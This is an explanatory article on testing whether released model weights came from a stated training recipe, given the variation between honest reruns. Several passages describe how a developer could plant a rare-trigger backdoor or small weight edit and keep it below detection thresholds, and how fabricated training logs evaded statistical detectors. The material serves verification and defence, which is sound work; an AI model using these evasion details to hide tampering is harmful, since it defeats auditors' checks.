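# Testing Released Model Weights Against the Natural Variation Between Training Runs

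## What a test of released weights decides, and why honest reruns differ

Developers sometimes publish a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, along with the data and code they say produced them. An outsider, called the verifier, can check that claim by running the training again and comparing the two sets of weights. The two sets usually differ even if the developer told the truth, so the verifier needs a rule for how large a difference to accept. One way to set that rule is with a statistical hypothesis test. The verifier repeats the honest training several times, measures how much the results differ from one another, and rejects the published weights only if they differ from the reruns by more than honest runs plausibly would.

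*TabOmics* (2026) presents small models for tables of biological measurements. The published package contains a configuration file for each training stage, with the settings and seeds of the original runs. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.) Rerunning training from these files does not reproduce the published weights bit for bit. The developers explain that they had not set up the original runs on graphics processors (GPUs) to be exactly repeatable. They also ran several stages before fixing Python's hash seed, and without a fixed hash seed, the recorded seeds do not regenerate the same synthetic training tables.

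An outsider's rerun would fail to match the published weights if somebody had altered the file after training, or if the developers had trained on an extra dataset they didn't list. But an honest rerun can also fail to match, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of tampering. The size of the mismatch might be evidence, once the verifier knows what size to expect from honest runs.

The developer claims to have produced the weights with a particular recipe, which consists of the data, data order, code, settings and seeds. A reproduction is an honest training run that follows all or part of the recipe to check the weights.

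### Sources of variation between honest runs

Training starts from random weights. It repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, uses the gradient to find the direction that would reduce the model's error on them, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list several sources of randomness in this process: the initial weights, the shuffling of the data into batches, random changes to the training examples such as flipping an image, random operations inside the model, and low-level arithmetic. The best-known random operation inside the model is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.

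Everything on that list except the arithmetic comes from a pseudorandom generator, so publishing the seeds makes it repeatable in principle, but only within one software environment. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms.

The arithmetic is harder to pin down. Computers store real numbers to a limited number of binary digits and round after each operation, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the machine adds first. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic the two orders give:

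(10.02 + 13.162813…) + 0.2 = 23.3828144…

(10.02 + 0.2) + 13.162813… = 23.3828125

The two sums differ by about two millionths. Rounding them to a 16-bit format gives 23.390625 and 23.375, which makes the gap about eight thousand times larger. The midpoint between them is 23.3828125. The larger sum is just above this midpoint and rounds up, while the smaller sum is exactly on it and rounds down.

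A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial results in an order that can vary. With atomic operations, for example, threads add to a shared total as they finish, and the finishing order can change from run to run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names these operations as a source of variation, together with the automatic choice of algorithms. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain that the software makes this choice by timing several GPU routines on the hardware and input shape at hand, then using the fastest. Two runs can therefore use different routines, which add in different orders. Changing the type of GPU introduces more variation. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPU types differ in the number and size of their compute units and in their caches, and that software divides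 the same matrix multiplication differently on each.

In a single operation, this noise is very small. Summers and Dinneen measured an output difference of 0.003% in a test of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. No seed controls the noise, so a user can only switch it off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%.

But training greatly magnifies small differences. The same researchers trained an image classifier deterministically, then trained it again after changing a single weight in the first layer by the smallest step the 32-bit format allows. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (a full pass through the data), 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the models themselves were still different. Over many such runs, one-bit changes produced nearly as much variability as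 all the other sources combined. Anything that changes the weights at all seems to cause similar variability.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports training reruns with every random choice held constant. On a CPU, the reruns gave models with identical predictions. On a GPU, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the final models disagreed significantly.

### The test and its two errors

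The null hypothesis is that the released weights came from the recipe. To test it, the verifier computes a test statistic *T*, a single number that compares the released weights with one or more reproductions. The distance from the released weights to the nearest reproduction would be a simple choice. The null distribution is the distribution of *T* when the null hypothesis is true, and the verifier estimates it from repeated honest runs. The tolerance *τ* is the largest value of *T* at which the verifier still accepts. Two kinds of error are possible:

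- A false reject occurs when *T* > *τ* although the weights did come from the recipe.
- A false accept occurs when *T* ≤ *τ* although the weights came from something else, or somebody altered them afterwards.

Power is the probability of rejecting weights altered in a specified way, and equals one minus the false-accept rate for that alteration.

A test's power has to be stated for a specified departure from the recipe. Anyone with enough computing resources can sample the null distribution by running the recipe, but there is no corresponding distribution of dishonest releases to sample. A test might have power close to one against a model trained on mislabelled data and almost none against a model trained for a few extra steps. The formal definition in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reflects this asymmetry. It requires the verifier to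 accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − *δ*₁, and to reject a false one with probability at least 1 − *δ*₂ against every adversary with feasible computing resources. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud acknowledge that the theory of deep learning cannot yet support a proof of the second requirement, so they test their methods against a range of attacks instead.

For a given statistic, lowering the tolerance raises both the power and the false-reject rate. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proves, under mild conditions, that for any required rate of accepting honest training steps there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it, and for any cap on accepted forgeries there is a largest tolerance that respects it. If the largest permitted tolerance is below the smallest required one, no tolerance meets both requirements.

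Two papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking scientific training runs, treats an alarm as the positive result, so a false positive is an honest run that the verifier wrongly rejects. Fang and colleagues treat a valid step as the positive result, so they use the term for a forged step that the verifier wrongly accepts. A false-positive rate of 5% would therefore mean that one honest run in twenty fails in *SciCheck*, but that one forgery in twenty passes in the other paper. The terms "false reject" and "false accept" avoid this confusion.

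### Four null hypotheses

The claim "the weights came from the recipe" does not specify how closely a rerun must follow the original. A verifier can hold nearly everything fixed or only the data, code and settings, and each choice gives a different null distribution. The claim has four useful versions, listed here from narrowest to widest.

| Null hypothesis | What the rerun shares with the original | What can still vary | What the developer must disclose |
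|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Seeds, data order, software, machine, deterministic routines | Nothing, if the settings work | The full recipe, exact software versions and every determinism setting, plus access to an equivalent machine |
| Same hardware | Seeds, data order, software, type of hardware | Order of addition and choice of GPU routines | The full recipe, software versions, type and arrangement of the hardware |
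| Different hardware | Seeds and data order | Also how each type of chip divides the arithmetic | The full recipe and software versions, preferably with the original hardware named |
| New seed | Data, code and settings | Also initial weights, data order and dropout | Data, code and settings; no seeds |

Under the deterministic null, the tolerance can be zero, so a single differing bit is grounds for rejection. The developer must have used deterministic routines from the start of training, since they can't be added to a finished run. This requirement alone rules out the test for *TabOmics*. The developer must also disclose small details of the setup. The steps in vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to exact repetition in training software called vime, include uninstalling one software package, switching on deterministic modes in two libraries and setting several environment variables. Suliman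 and colleagues accept that a verifier with the original hardware and software can insist on zero error, and think that high-stakes uses such as medical data may need it, but they call it unrealistic as a general requirement.

Deterministic settings do not always make reruns match. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the full training of two image classifiers from the same initial weights and with the same batches. They expressed the resulting error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently with the same method. For the smaller classifier, the error was 0.96 with ordinary routines and 0.57 with PyTorch's deterministic ones. For the larger classifier, the deterministic routines did not reduce the error. A verifier who plans to use zero tolerance should first run the recipe twice and check that the results agree.

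The same-hardware null does not require deterministic routines. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for its Primus training software, similarly distinguishes "reproducible (seeded)" from "bitwise-deterministic" runs, and notes that fixing the seeds adds little overhead. The developer must still disclose enough to determine every batch. A seed is enough only if the verifier's software produces the same shuffling from it, which is a reason to publish the batch indices themselves, as Jia and colleagues require.

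A verifier without the original type of chip has to use the different-hardware null. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged. The verifier therefore has to sample reruns across hardware, and knowing which hardware the developer used helps because the sample can then include it. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, samples across hardware in advance. Before the provider starts, an auditor trains honestly for a few short intervals, replays each on several types of accelerator, and sets the tolerance from the spread of the results. *RepDL*, a software library from Microsoft, is meant to remove hardware noise by making training bit-identical across computing environments. Where such methods work, the verifier can use the deterministic null without the original machine.

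The new-seed null requires the least from the developer, but it tests the weaker claim that this data and this procedure could have produced a model like the released one. Nguyen and colleagues start from the premise that two runs from different initial weights end at different, equally valid parameters, so a verifier has no single correct answer to recompute. The new-seed null also applies to the *TabOmics* stages that ran without a fixed hash seed, because rerunning them draws new synthetic tables.

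A wider null distribution forces a looser tolerance. If the verifier is willing to reject 5% of honest releases, the tolerance is the 95th percentile of the null distribution, and every additional source of variation tends to raise that percentile. Suppose somebody trains the released model for a few extra steps to plant a hidden behaviour, and the weights move by one hundredth of the reference distance. A working deterministic test rejects the result, but a test that compares weights across new seeds has almost no chance of detecting the change, because honest models already lie a full reference distance apart.

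The four are spaced very unevenly, though. When the verifier repeats a whole run, the instability of training makes the same-hardware null nearly as wide as the new-seed null, as the figure of 0.96 from Jia and colleagues suggests. Summers and Dinneen found the same in the models' behaviour. Pairs of models that differed only through cuDNN's noise disagreed on 10.5% of test images, and pairs that differed in every source of randomness disagreed on 10.7%. Publishing the seeds therefore helps the verifier little when repeating a complete run, unless the arithmetic is also deterministic. It helps much more for short stretches, because the error after a single training step was only about 0.001 of the reference distance in the experiments of Jia and colleagues.

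The choice of null also affects what a rejection means. A verifier who applied the deterministic null to *TabOmics* would reject weights that the developers say they produced as described. A rejection is evidence against the recipe and the assumptions about the computing environment taken together, so a wrong library version can cause one as easily as a hidden dataset.

### What acceptance leaves open

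If *T* falls within the tolerance, the verifier has failed to find a discrepancy larger than honest variation. How informative this result is depends on the power of the test. If the tolerance is loose enough, every release passes, including altered ones, so the verifier learns nothing from a pass. A verifier who wants positive evidence of authenticity has to reverse the hypotheses and presume the release inauthentic until the data show otherwise.

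Choi and colleagues expect that any check that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points, and they concentrate on catching large differences.

A tighter tolerance cannot catch a false recipe that reproduces the released weights. In the crudest forgery that Choi and colleagues describe, the developer claims that the final weights were the initial ones and that no training steps followed. A rerun then matches exactly but shows nothing about where the weights came from. The researchers propose deriving the seed from the dataset, so that the developer cannot pick convenient initial weights.

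Subtler forgeries swap a training batch for a different one with almost the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues found that existing attacks of this kind often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger than the hardware noise in honest reruns, so a tolerance set close to that noise catches them, but a looser one may not.

Statistics recorded during training are easier to fake than weights. Nguyen and colleagues built fabricated runs that replayed genuine training statistics, and none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell these from honest runs. They caught the fabricated runs by re-executing randomly chosen stretches of the training.

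The test checks only where the weights came from. If the published dataset contains examples that plant a hidden behaviour, a model trained on it exactly as described will still pass.

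## What is compared: weight distances, behaviour and training statistics

Before testing, the verifier must reduce the released model and the reproductions to a single number, the test statistic *T*. This number can come from the weights, the models' answers to test inputs, or records the developer kept during training.

### Distances between weights

Suppose the verifier writes out the weights of two models in the same order, as two long lists *a* and *b*. There are four common measures of how far apart they are:

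- The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.
- The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)².
- The l∞ distance is the largest single difference.
- The cosine distance is 1 − *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, meaning its l2 distance from zero. It depends only on the angle between the two lists, so doubling every weight in one model leaves it unchanged.

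These distances can reflect a change to any part of the model, including parts that no test input exercises, but they don't show what the change does.

A raw distance is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many weights a model has and how large they are. Jia and colleagues therefore divide it by a reference distance, which is the average distance between two models that share an architecture, dataset and method of drawing initial weights but have different initial weights and batches. They treat the reference distance as an upper limit for any tolerance, since two models that far apart should not count as related. The l2 reference distance was 71.4 for ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but only 58.2 for ResNet-50, a much deeper classifier trained on CIFAR-100, so the same raw distance is a larger fraction of the reference distance for ResNet-50.

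The reproduction error is the distance between the logged weights and the weights a verifier gets by redoing the same steps. Suliman and colleagues report the largest l2 distance over all the checkpoints they recomputed. They do not divide it by a reference distance, so their figures are in different units from those of Jia and colleagues.

### How far full reruns end from the original

Jia and colleagues reran training with the original initial weights and batches, for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. The table gives their results for ResNet-20. The last three columns show reproduction errors as fractions of the reference distance in the same row.

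| Distance | Reference distance | One training step | Full rerun | Full rerun, deterministic routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 27,205 ± 57 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.974 ± 0.004 | 0.582 ± 0.004 |
| l2 | 71.43 ± 0.24 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.955 ± 0.004 | 0.569 ± 0.004 |
| l∞ | 2.68 ± 0.27 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.769 ± 0.052 | 0.307 ± 0.035 |
| Cosine | 0.830 ± 0.005 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | 0.460 ± 0.007 |

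A full rerun with ordinary routines ends almost as far from the original as an unrelated model does. Its l2 distance is 0.955, compared with 1 for an unrelated model. The gap seems wider in l∞ distance, but that distance depends on a single weight and varies much more. The l∞ reference distance has a spread of about 10%, so the gap is only a little over twice the spread, compared with more than ten times for l2 and cosine distance.

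The deterministic routines made training much slower and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues think the routines failed to help with ResNet-50 because PyTorch's settings probably do not cover the main source of randomness in that model.

These are small image classifiers from 2021, but a recent experiment on a language model gave nearly the same result. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took a one-billion-parameter model from DataDecide, a family of openly released language models. It had been trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) over 69,369 steps. They retrained it from scratch twice with its original seed, and the initial weights exactly matched the released initial weights.

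Each distance is the l2 distance between two sets of weights, divided by the length of the reference model's weights. In short test runs with a shared seed, the weights already differed by 0.0000025 at step 1 and by about 0.02 at step 100. In the full reruns, the distance had reached about 0.85 by step 2,500, less than 4% of the way through training. At the end of training, both reruns were 0.944 from the released model and 0.935 from each other.

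The cosine similarity between the first rerun and the released model was 0.110, against 0.0004 for two released models with different seeds, so the shared seed left a slight similarity in the weights. A verifier gains little by measuring both l2 and cosine distance here, because the relative l2 distance between two models whose weight vectors have equal norm is √(2(1 − cos)). For a cosine of 0.110 this formula gives 1.33, close to the 1.34 that Chang and colleagues measured.

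The two measures differ when the overall size of the weights changes. A file containing only zeros has a relative l2 distance of exactly 1 from any model, while an honest rerun of the one-billion-parameter model is further from the original, at 1.34. A verifier who set the tolerance from full reruns and checked only l2 distance would therefore accept the file of zeros. Also checking the norm of the weights, or running the model, would detect the zeros.

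### The smallest edit that a full rerun can reveal

The ResNet-20 figures allow a rough estimate of how large an edit has to be before it shows. Suppose a developer trains honestly and then alters the finished weights, moving them by *e* reference distances. The difference between the released model and the verifier's rerun now has two components, the honest noise of length 0.955 and the edit of length *e*. If θ is the angle between them, the new distance *d* satisfies:

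*d*² = 0.955² + *e*² + 2 × 0.955 × *e* × cos θ

If the edit's direction is unrelated to the noise, the last term is close to zero. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*N*, and *N* here is the number of weights. So:

*d* = √(0.955² + *e*²)

If the ±0.004 in the table is a standard deviation, an edit must have size *e* = √(0.963² − 0.955²) ≈ 0.12 to raise the distance *T* by two standard deviations, from 0.955 to 0.963. That is about an eighth of the distance between two unrelated models, and it raises *T* by less than 1%.

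Even then, if the noise is normally distributed and the verifier accepts a 5% false-reject rate, the test will detect an edit of this size only about 64% of the time. To detect an edit 95% of the time, the test needs *e* to be about 0.16.

The noise hides the edit because their squares add. For small shifts, *e* is roughly √(2 × 0.955 × shift), so the verifier has to cut the spread to a quarter to halve the smallest detectable edit. Reducing the noise itself helps far more. For a single training step, with an error of 0.001 ± 0.001, the same calculation gives a smallest detectable edit of about 0.003, roughly forty times smaller.

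The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Jia and colleagues do not say what "±" denotes or how many runs are behind it. If it were the standard error of a mean over five runs, the standard deviation would be about 0.009 and the smallest detectable edit about 0.19.
- The verifier knows the average honest distance exactly. With only a few reruns this is not true, and the detectable edit is larger.
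- The edit's direction is unrelated to the noise. A developer who has made several reruns could choose a direction that brings the released weights closer to all of them, as shrinking the weights does, and use the room gained to hide a larger edit.
- The developer makes the edit after training ends.

The last assumption matters because training can amplify an early change. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and trained both deterministically on identical batches. They measured the loss barrier between the two final models, which is the largest rise in training loss along the straight line between their weights. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier, but the same changes produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training.

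A developer who adds one unlisted batch at the start of training should therefore end up about as far from the verifier's rerun as an honest developer would. The batch changes the final weights, but *T* does not detect the change, because honest reruns differ from each other just as much. The same batch added near the end of training would change the weights less, and the change would probably be smaller than the smallest detectable edit.

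### Matching interchangeable hidden units

Part of the distance between two models' weights could come only from the order of their hidden units. If two hidden units in a layer are swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but its l2 distance from the original may be large. Weight matching searches for the ordering of one model's units that brings its weights closest to the other's.

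Evidence suggests that honest reruns do not differ mainly in the order of their units, so matching the units probably would not shrink the null distribution enough to make small edits visible. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) found that matching does not significantly reduce the l2 distance between models trained from different seeds. Kwok and colleagues studied a case closer to a same-seed rerun, in which two networks share their initial weights and diverge after a tiny change, and found that matching did not reduce the loss barrier at all. They conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might find a reordering that theirs missed. They did not report l2 distances after matching but, citing Ito and colleagues, expect that these would hardly fall.

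Matching still helps when a developer deliberately shuffles the units of a stolen or altered model to make it look unrelated to its source. The verifier can also compare singular values, which describe how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its inputs along each of its main directions. Ito and colleagues show that reordering units leaves singular values unchanged. However, an edit that rotates a matrix's main directions without changing the amount of stretching also leaves them unchanged, so this comparison would not detect it.

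Harmless changes in file format need similar care, because a verifier who ignores them might measure a large distance between two copies of the same model. To load the DataDecide models into standard software, Chang and colleagues had to rename some blocks of weights and split others. They confirmed on sample inputs that the converted model's output scores stayed within 0.001 of the original's.

### Held-out loss and benchmark scores

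Weight distance is also a poor guide to how differently two models behave, which is a reason to compare behaviour directly. Kwok and colleagues found a strong relationship between l2 distance and loss barriers in small image classifiers, but little or none in fine-tuned language models.

The simplest behavioural statistic is held-out loss, the model's average error on data not used in training. For language models, researchers often convert it to perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A benchmark score is also an average, usually the share of test questions answered correctly. Neither statistic depends on the order of hidden units, and both can reveal training changes that affect the model's output on many inputs, such as using a much smaller dataset or stopping early.

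These averages differ little between honest runs. After step 10,000, the held-out losses of the two one-billion-parameter reruns stayed within 0.011 of the mean of three released models with different seeds. The released models differed from that mean by up to 0.008. The reruns' weights were nearly as far apart as those of unrelated models, but their perplexities differed by around 1%.

A verifier can set a tight tolerance when the null distribution is narrow, but only after measuring that distribution. In an earlier check, Chang and colleagues retrained a DataDecide model with 150 million parameters from its original seed. They had planned to set the tolerance from the spread between repeated evaluations of one released checkpoint, but no checkpoint had two evaluations. They instead required perplexity on each of eleven held-out datasets to be within 1% of the released run's value at every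 evaluated step. The honest rerun failed this test, with the largest difference, 4.7%, at step 10,000 and a difference of 2.0% remaining on one dataset at the final step.

To find out why, they trained the model again for 7,500 steps with the same seed on their own machines. The largest difference on any dataset ranged from 2.6% to 15.6% between their own two runs, depending on the step, and from 2.1% to 4.5% between the first rerun and the released model. So the first rerun was no further from the released model than honest runs were from each other. The tolerance was too tight, especially for a rule that took the worst of eleven datasets at many steps.

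Models with similar average scores can also disagree on many individual predictions. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier 100 times and found a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points in accuracy and 0.0072 in loss, although any two models disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images. For a small language model, perplexity averaged about 75 with a standard deviation of 0.18, but pairs of models disagreed on 17.4% of predictions. *Passport* (2022) reports the same pattern in a system that writes mathematical proofs about software. Over 20 training runs with identical code and data, the number of theorems proved varied by only 0.4%, or 38 theorems, but the set of theorems each model could prove varied much more.

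### Per-example agreement

A verifier can use this extra information by comparing the models one input at a time. The statistic might be the share of inputs on which two models give different answers, or the correlation between their scores across inputs. Either can detect a change that improves some answers and worsens others without changing the average. But honest models already disagree often. If they differ on 10.7% of test images, a verifier has to distinguish an edit that changes the answers to another 0.1% from that existing disagreement.

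Per-example agreement can still reveal differences that averages miss. Before their main experiment, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), starting from the pretrained weights named in the model card. They then compared how often their model and Ai2's refused prompts from seven collections. The refusal rates were within three percentage points on all seven, so the averages did not reveal a problem.

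The prompt-by-prompt comparison showed a difference. Across harmful prompts, the correlation between their model and Ai2's was 0.811, while two of their own models with different fine-tuning seeds had a correlation of 0.933. They then compared the weights. After the first fine-tuning stage, their model was at an l2 distance of 4,955 from Ai2's, while their own two models were 42.6 apart. The cause was that Ai2 had started from a different set of pretrained weights in the same repository.

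When they started again from those weights, the distance to Ai2's model fell to 15.6, well below the 47.9 between their own two seeds. They also repeated only the last fine-tuning stage, using Ai2's intermediate model and seed, and got a model 1.72 from the released weights. Running the same stage twice from their own intermediate model gave two models 1.67 apart with the seed fixed, and distances of about 3.05 when the seed changed. The released weights were about as close as an honest rerun should be, although this null distribution consisted of a single repeat.

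Weight distance worked well here because fine-tuning was short and started from a known point. The distance between two fine-tuning seeds was 42.6, less than 1% of the 4,955 between models from different starting weights. If the smallest detectable edit for a full pretraining rerun is anywhere near the 12% calculated for ResNet-20, a verifier who repeated all of pretraining could not detect a change with a distance of 42.6.

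A preset tolerance on behaviour can be tighter than the natural variation between honest training runs. The corrected reproduction failed the three-point rule on one prompt collection, where its refusal rate was 5.2 points below Ai2's. But the researchers' own two seeds differed by 5.6 points on that same collection.

### Edits that act only on rare inputs

Behavioural statistics cannot reveal a change that the test inputs do not trigger. Suppose a developer plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, and one input in a million contains it. A test set of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs has about a 1% chance of including the phrase. If it does not, and the model otherwise behaves as before, the loss, the benchmark score and every individual answer will be unchanged.

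Averaging over a much larger test set would still not reveal the edit. Suppose the phrase raises the loss on an affected input by 10, an enormous error. The average loss then rises by 10 divided by a million, or 0.00001. The standard deviation between honest runs in Summers and Dinneen's experiment was 0.0072, about 700 times larger. Accuracy is similarly insensitive. An edit that makes the model wrong on 50 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, which is less than two standard deviations in the same experiment.

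Per-example agreement works better once the phrase appears in the test set, because a verifier can look at the individual answer. But honest models disagree on a tenth or more of inputs, so one strange answer stands out only if it is of a kind that no honest model gives, and the verifier would have to know roughly what to look for.

Weight distance does not depend on the choice of test inputs, so in principle it covers this gap. But a rare behaviour may need only a small change to the weights, and the variation between full reruns hides changes that small. An edit that is small in weight space and rarely active could therefore go undetected even when the two kinds of statistic are combined.

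### Records from training

The developer may also publish training records, such as the loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) at each step, which a verifier can compare with the same records from a reproduction. The comparison can reveal a different learning rate, an interruption or a change of data partway through, none of which may be obvious from the final model. Like held-out loss, these records summarise a much larger object, so small differences appear in them late. In the short test runs of Chang and colleagues, the weights differed from step 1, but the gradient norm, logged to four digits, first differed between steps 4 and 6, and the loss between steps 7 and 26. A developer can also fabricate the records, and they don't show edits made after training.

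A saved copy of the initial weights is more useful because it predates all the noise of training. Chang and colleagues compared the starting weights of the released DataDecide runs with the weights the training code generates from each candidate seed. For each run they checked, one seed reproduced every weight exactly, so this comparison can use a tolerance of zero. The other seeds they tried matched only the normalisation weights, which all start at one.

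If the developer has not disclosed the seed, the verifier can still test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the claimed distribution. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of weights in each layer with the one expected at initialisation. At a significance level of 0.01, it detected training in ResNet-20 after an average of seven steps, and in ResNet-50 after one. This would expose a developer who presented trained weights as the random starting point.

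## Variation between runs with different seeds

If a developer does not publish the seeds, the verifier has to use the new-seed null. Measuring that null distribution requires training the same model many times, which few people have done with language models because even one full training run is expensive. One of the first large collections of such runs was for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that learns by filling in hidden words in a text. Thousands of papers study BERT, mostly using a few published sets of weights.

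Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 models with BERT's code and procedure, changing a few settings. The models share the 12-layer BERT-Base architecture and differ in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. Each run took two million steps, with 256 text sequences per step. The researchers also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, 140 in total.

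Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an artifact (one set of weights) and the procedure that made it, which includes the architecture, training data, initialization method and loss function. They worried about researchers who study one artifact and draw conclusions about the procedure. A verifier instead starts from a known procedure and asks whether one artifact could have come from it. Both need to know how much runs differ, but they need different statistics.

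### The Multi-Bootstrap

For researchers who want to draw conclusions about a procedure, Sellam and colleagues propose a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. Suppose 25 models answer the same 1,000 test questions. The results form a table with one row per question and one column per seed. The average over the whole table, θ̂, is an estimate of θ, the average score over all possible seeds and questions. The Multi-Bootstrap estimates how far θ̂ is likely to be from θ:

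1. Draw 25 columns at random with replacement, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 rows in the same way.
3. Score each drawn model on the drawn questions, and average these scores to get a new value, θ̂*.
4. Repeat many times. The paper's examples use 1,000 repetitions.

The spread of θ̂* around θ̂ approximates the spread of θ̂ around θ. This has been proved for large numbers of seeds and questions when the score is an average over questions.

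Resampling both seeds and questions matters because the entries in the table are not independent. Entries in the same column share a model, and entries in the same row share a question. In one comparison of two methods for reducing gender bias, the *p*-value was 0.132 when the researchers resampled both, 0.005 when they resampled only seeds, and 0.053 when they resampled only questions. Resampling only one would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

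The Multi-Bootstrap gives the uncertainty of the average score over seeds, which is much smaller than the range in which a single new run might fall. If scores have a standard deviation of *s* between seeds, the average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. The difference between a new run and that average has a standard deviation of *s*√(1 + 1/*n*), which is √(*n* + 1) times larger, or about 5 times larger for 25 runs.

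A verifier who used the 95% interval for the 25 models' average score as a tolerance would reject about 70% of honest new runs, assuming normally distributed scores and ignoring the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Adding more reproductions would raise that share, since the interval would shrink while the spread of honest runs stayed the same. The verifier needs the 25 models' individual scores to set the tolerance.

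### The original BERT as a 26th run

The 25 models can be used to test the whole approach on a real release, the original BERT. Sellam and colleagues compared it with their models on eight language tasks from the GLUE collection and on two versions of SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage. On most tasks, the original scored within the range of the 25 models. It scored higher than all of them on QQP, a GLUE task about whether two questions mean the same thing, and lower than them on SQuAD.

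If the original and the 25 new runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels doesn't change their joint distribution, the original is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking on a given task. It therefore has a 2 in 26 chance (7.7%) of being highest or lowest.

If a released model scores higher or lower than all 25 runs on one benchmark, that is weak evidence that it wasn't trained with the stated recipe, and ten benchmarks give ten chances for this to happen. If the benchmarks were independent, a 26th run of the same recipe would be highest or lowest on at least one of them 55% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because a model that does well on one task tends to do well on others.

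The SQuAD 2.0 result looks stronger because the gap was large, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points in the new models' favor (*p* < 0.001). This *p*-value comes from the Multi-Bootstrap, which compares the average score of the 25 new models with the original's score and treats the original's score as fixed, so it is not the probability that an honest run would score this low. Sellam and colleagues advise reading such comparisons conservatively, because one model gives no information about the variance of the procedure that produced it.

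There is also a good reason to doubt that the runs were exchangeable. The new procedure differed from the original in at least three ways:

- **Training length.** The original trained for one million steps, and the new models for two million.
- **Sequence length.** The original used sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of training and 512 for the rest. The new models used 512 throughout.
- **Data.** The exact original dataset was not available, so the researchers used a more recent version that others had collected from books and Wikipedia by the same method.

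In an appendix, they describe trying to match the original more closely. After one million training steps, their models matched it on SQuAD but did worse on GLUE. After two million, the models matched it on GLUE but did significantly better on SQuAD. The researchers found it difficult to match the original on every task with one set of settings.

A verifier who relied on SQuAD might have rejected the original BERT, although these results contain no evidence of tampering. The missing dataset and the changed settings are more likely explanations. Similarly, the wrong starting weights explained the OLMo 2 mismatch that Chang and colleagues found. After a rejection, the verifier should first check whether their reconstruction of the recipe is complete.

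Results in the appendix also suggest that benchmark scores are poor at detecting some large departures from a training recipe. For each of five seeds, the researchers compared the same run after one million and two million steps. Accuracy on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 83.7% to 84.4% (*p* < 0.001). On two smaller tasks, RTE and MRPC, they found no statistically significant benefit from the extra training.

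Even the MNLI result depended on comparing each run with itself at the two training lengths, which removes much of the variation between seeds. The bootstrap distributions for the two lengths overlapped heavily. A verifier can make this comparison for a released model only if the developer publishes an earlier checkpoint from the same run. A developer who trained for twice as long as claimed could therefore easily pass a test based on these scores.

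### When two honest seeds differ significantly

Some properties vary between seeds much more than accuracy does. Sellam and colleagues used their models in systems that identify which noun a pronoun refers to, and tested the systems on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's gender associations for each occupation and US employment statistics. Accuracy was 62.6% ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

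Part of this range comes from randomness in training the pronoun system on top of BERT. To separate this from randomness in BERT's own training, the researchers trained five pronoun systems on each BERT model and averaged their scores. These averages were 0.45 ± 0.11. When they instead averaged random groups of five systems, regardless of BERT model, the spread fell to ± 0.05, so most of the variation came from BERT's own training.

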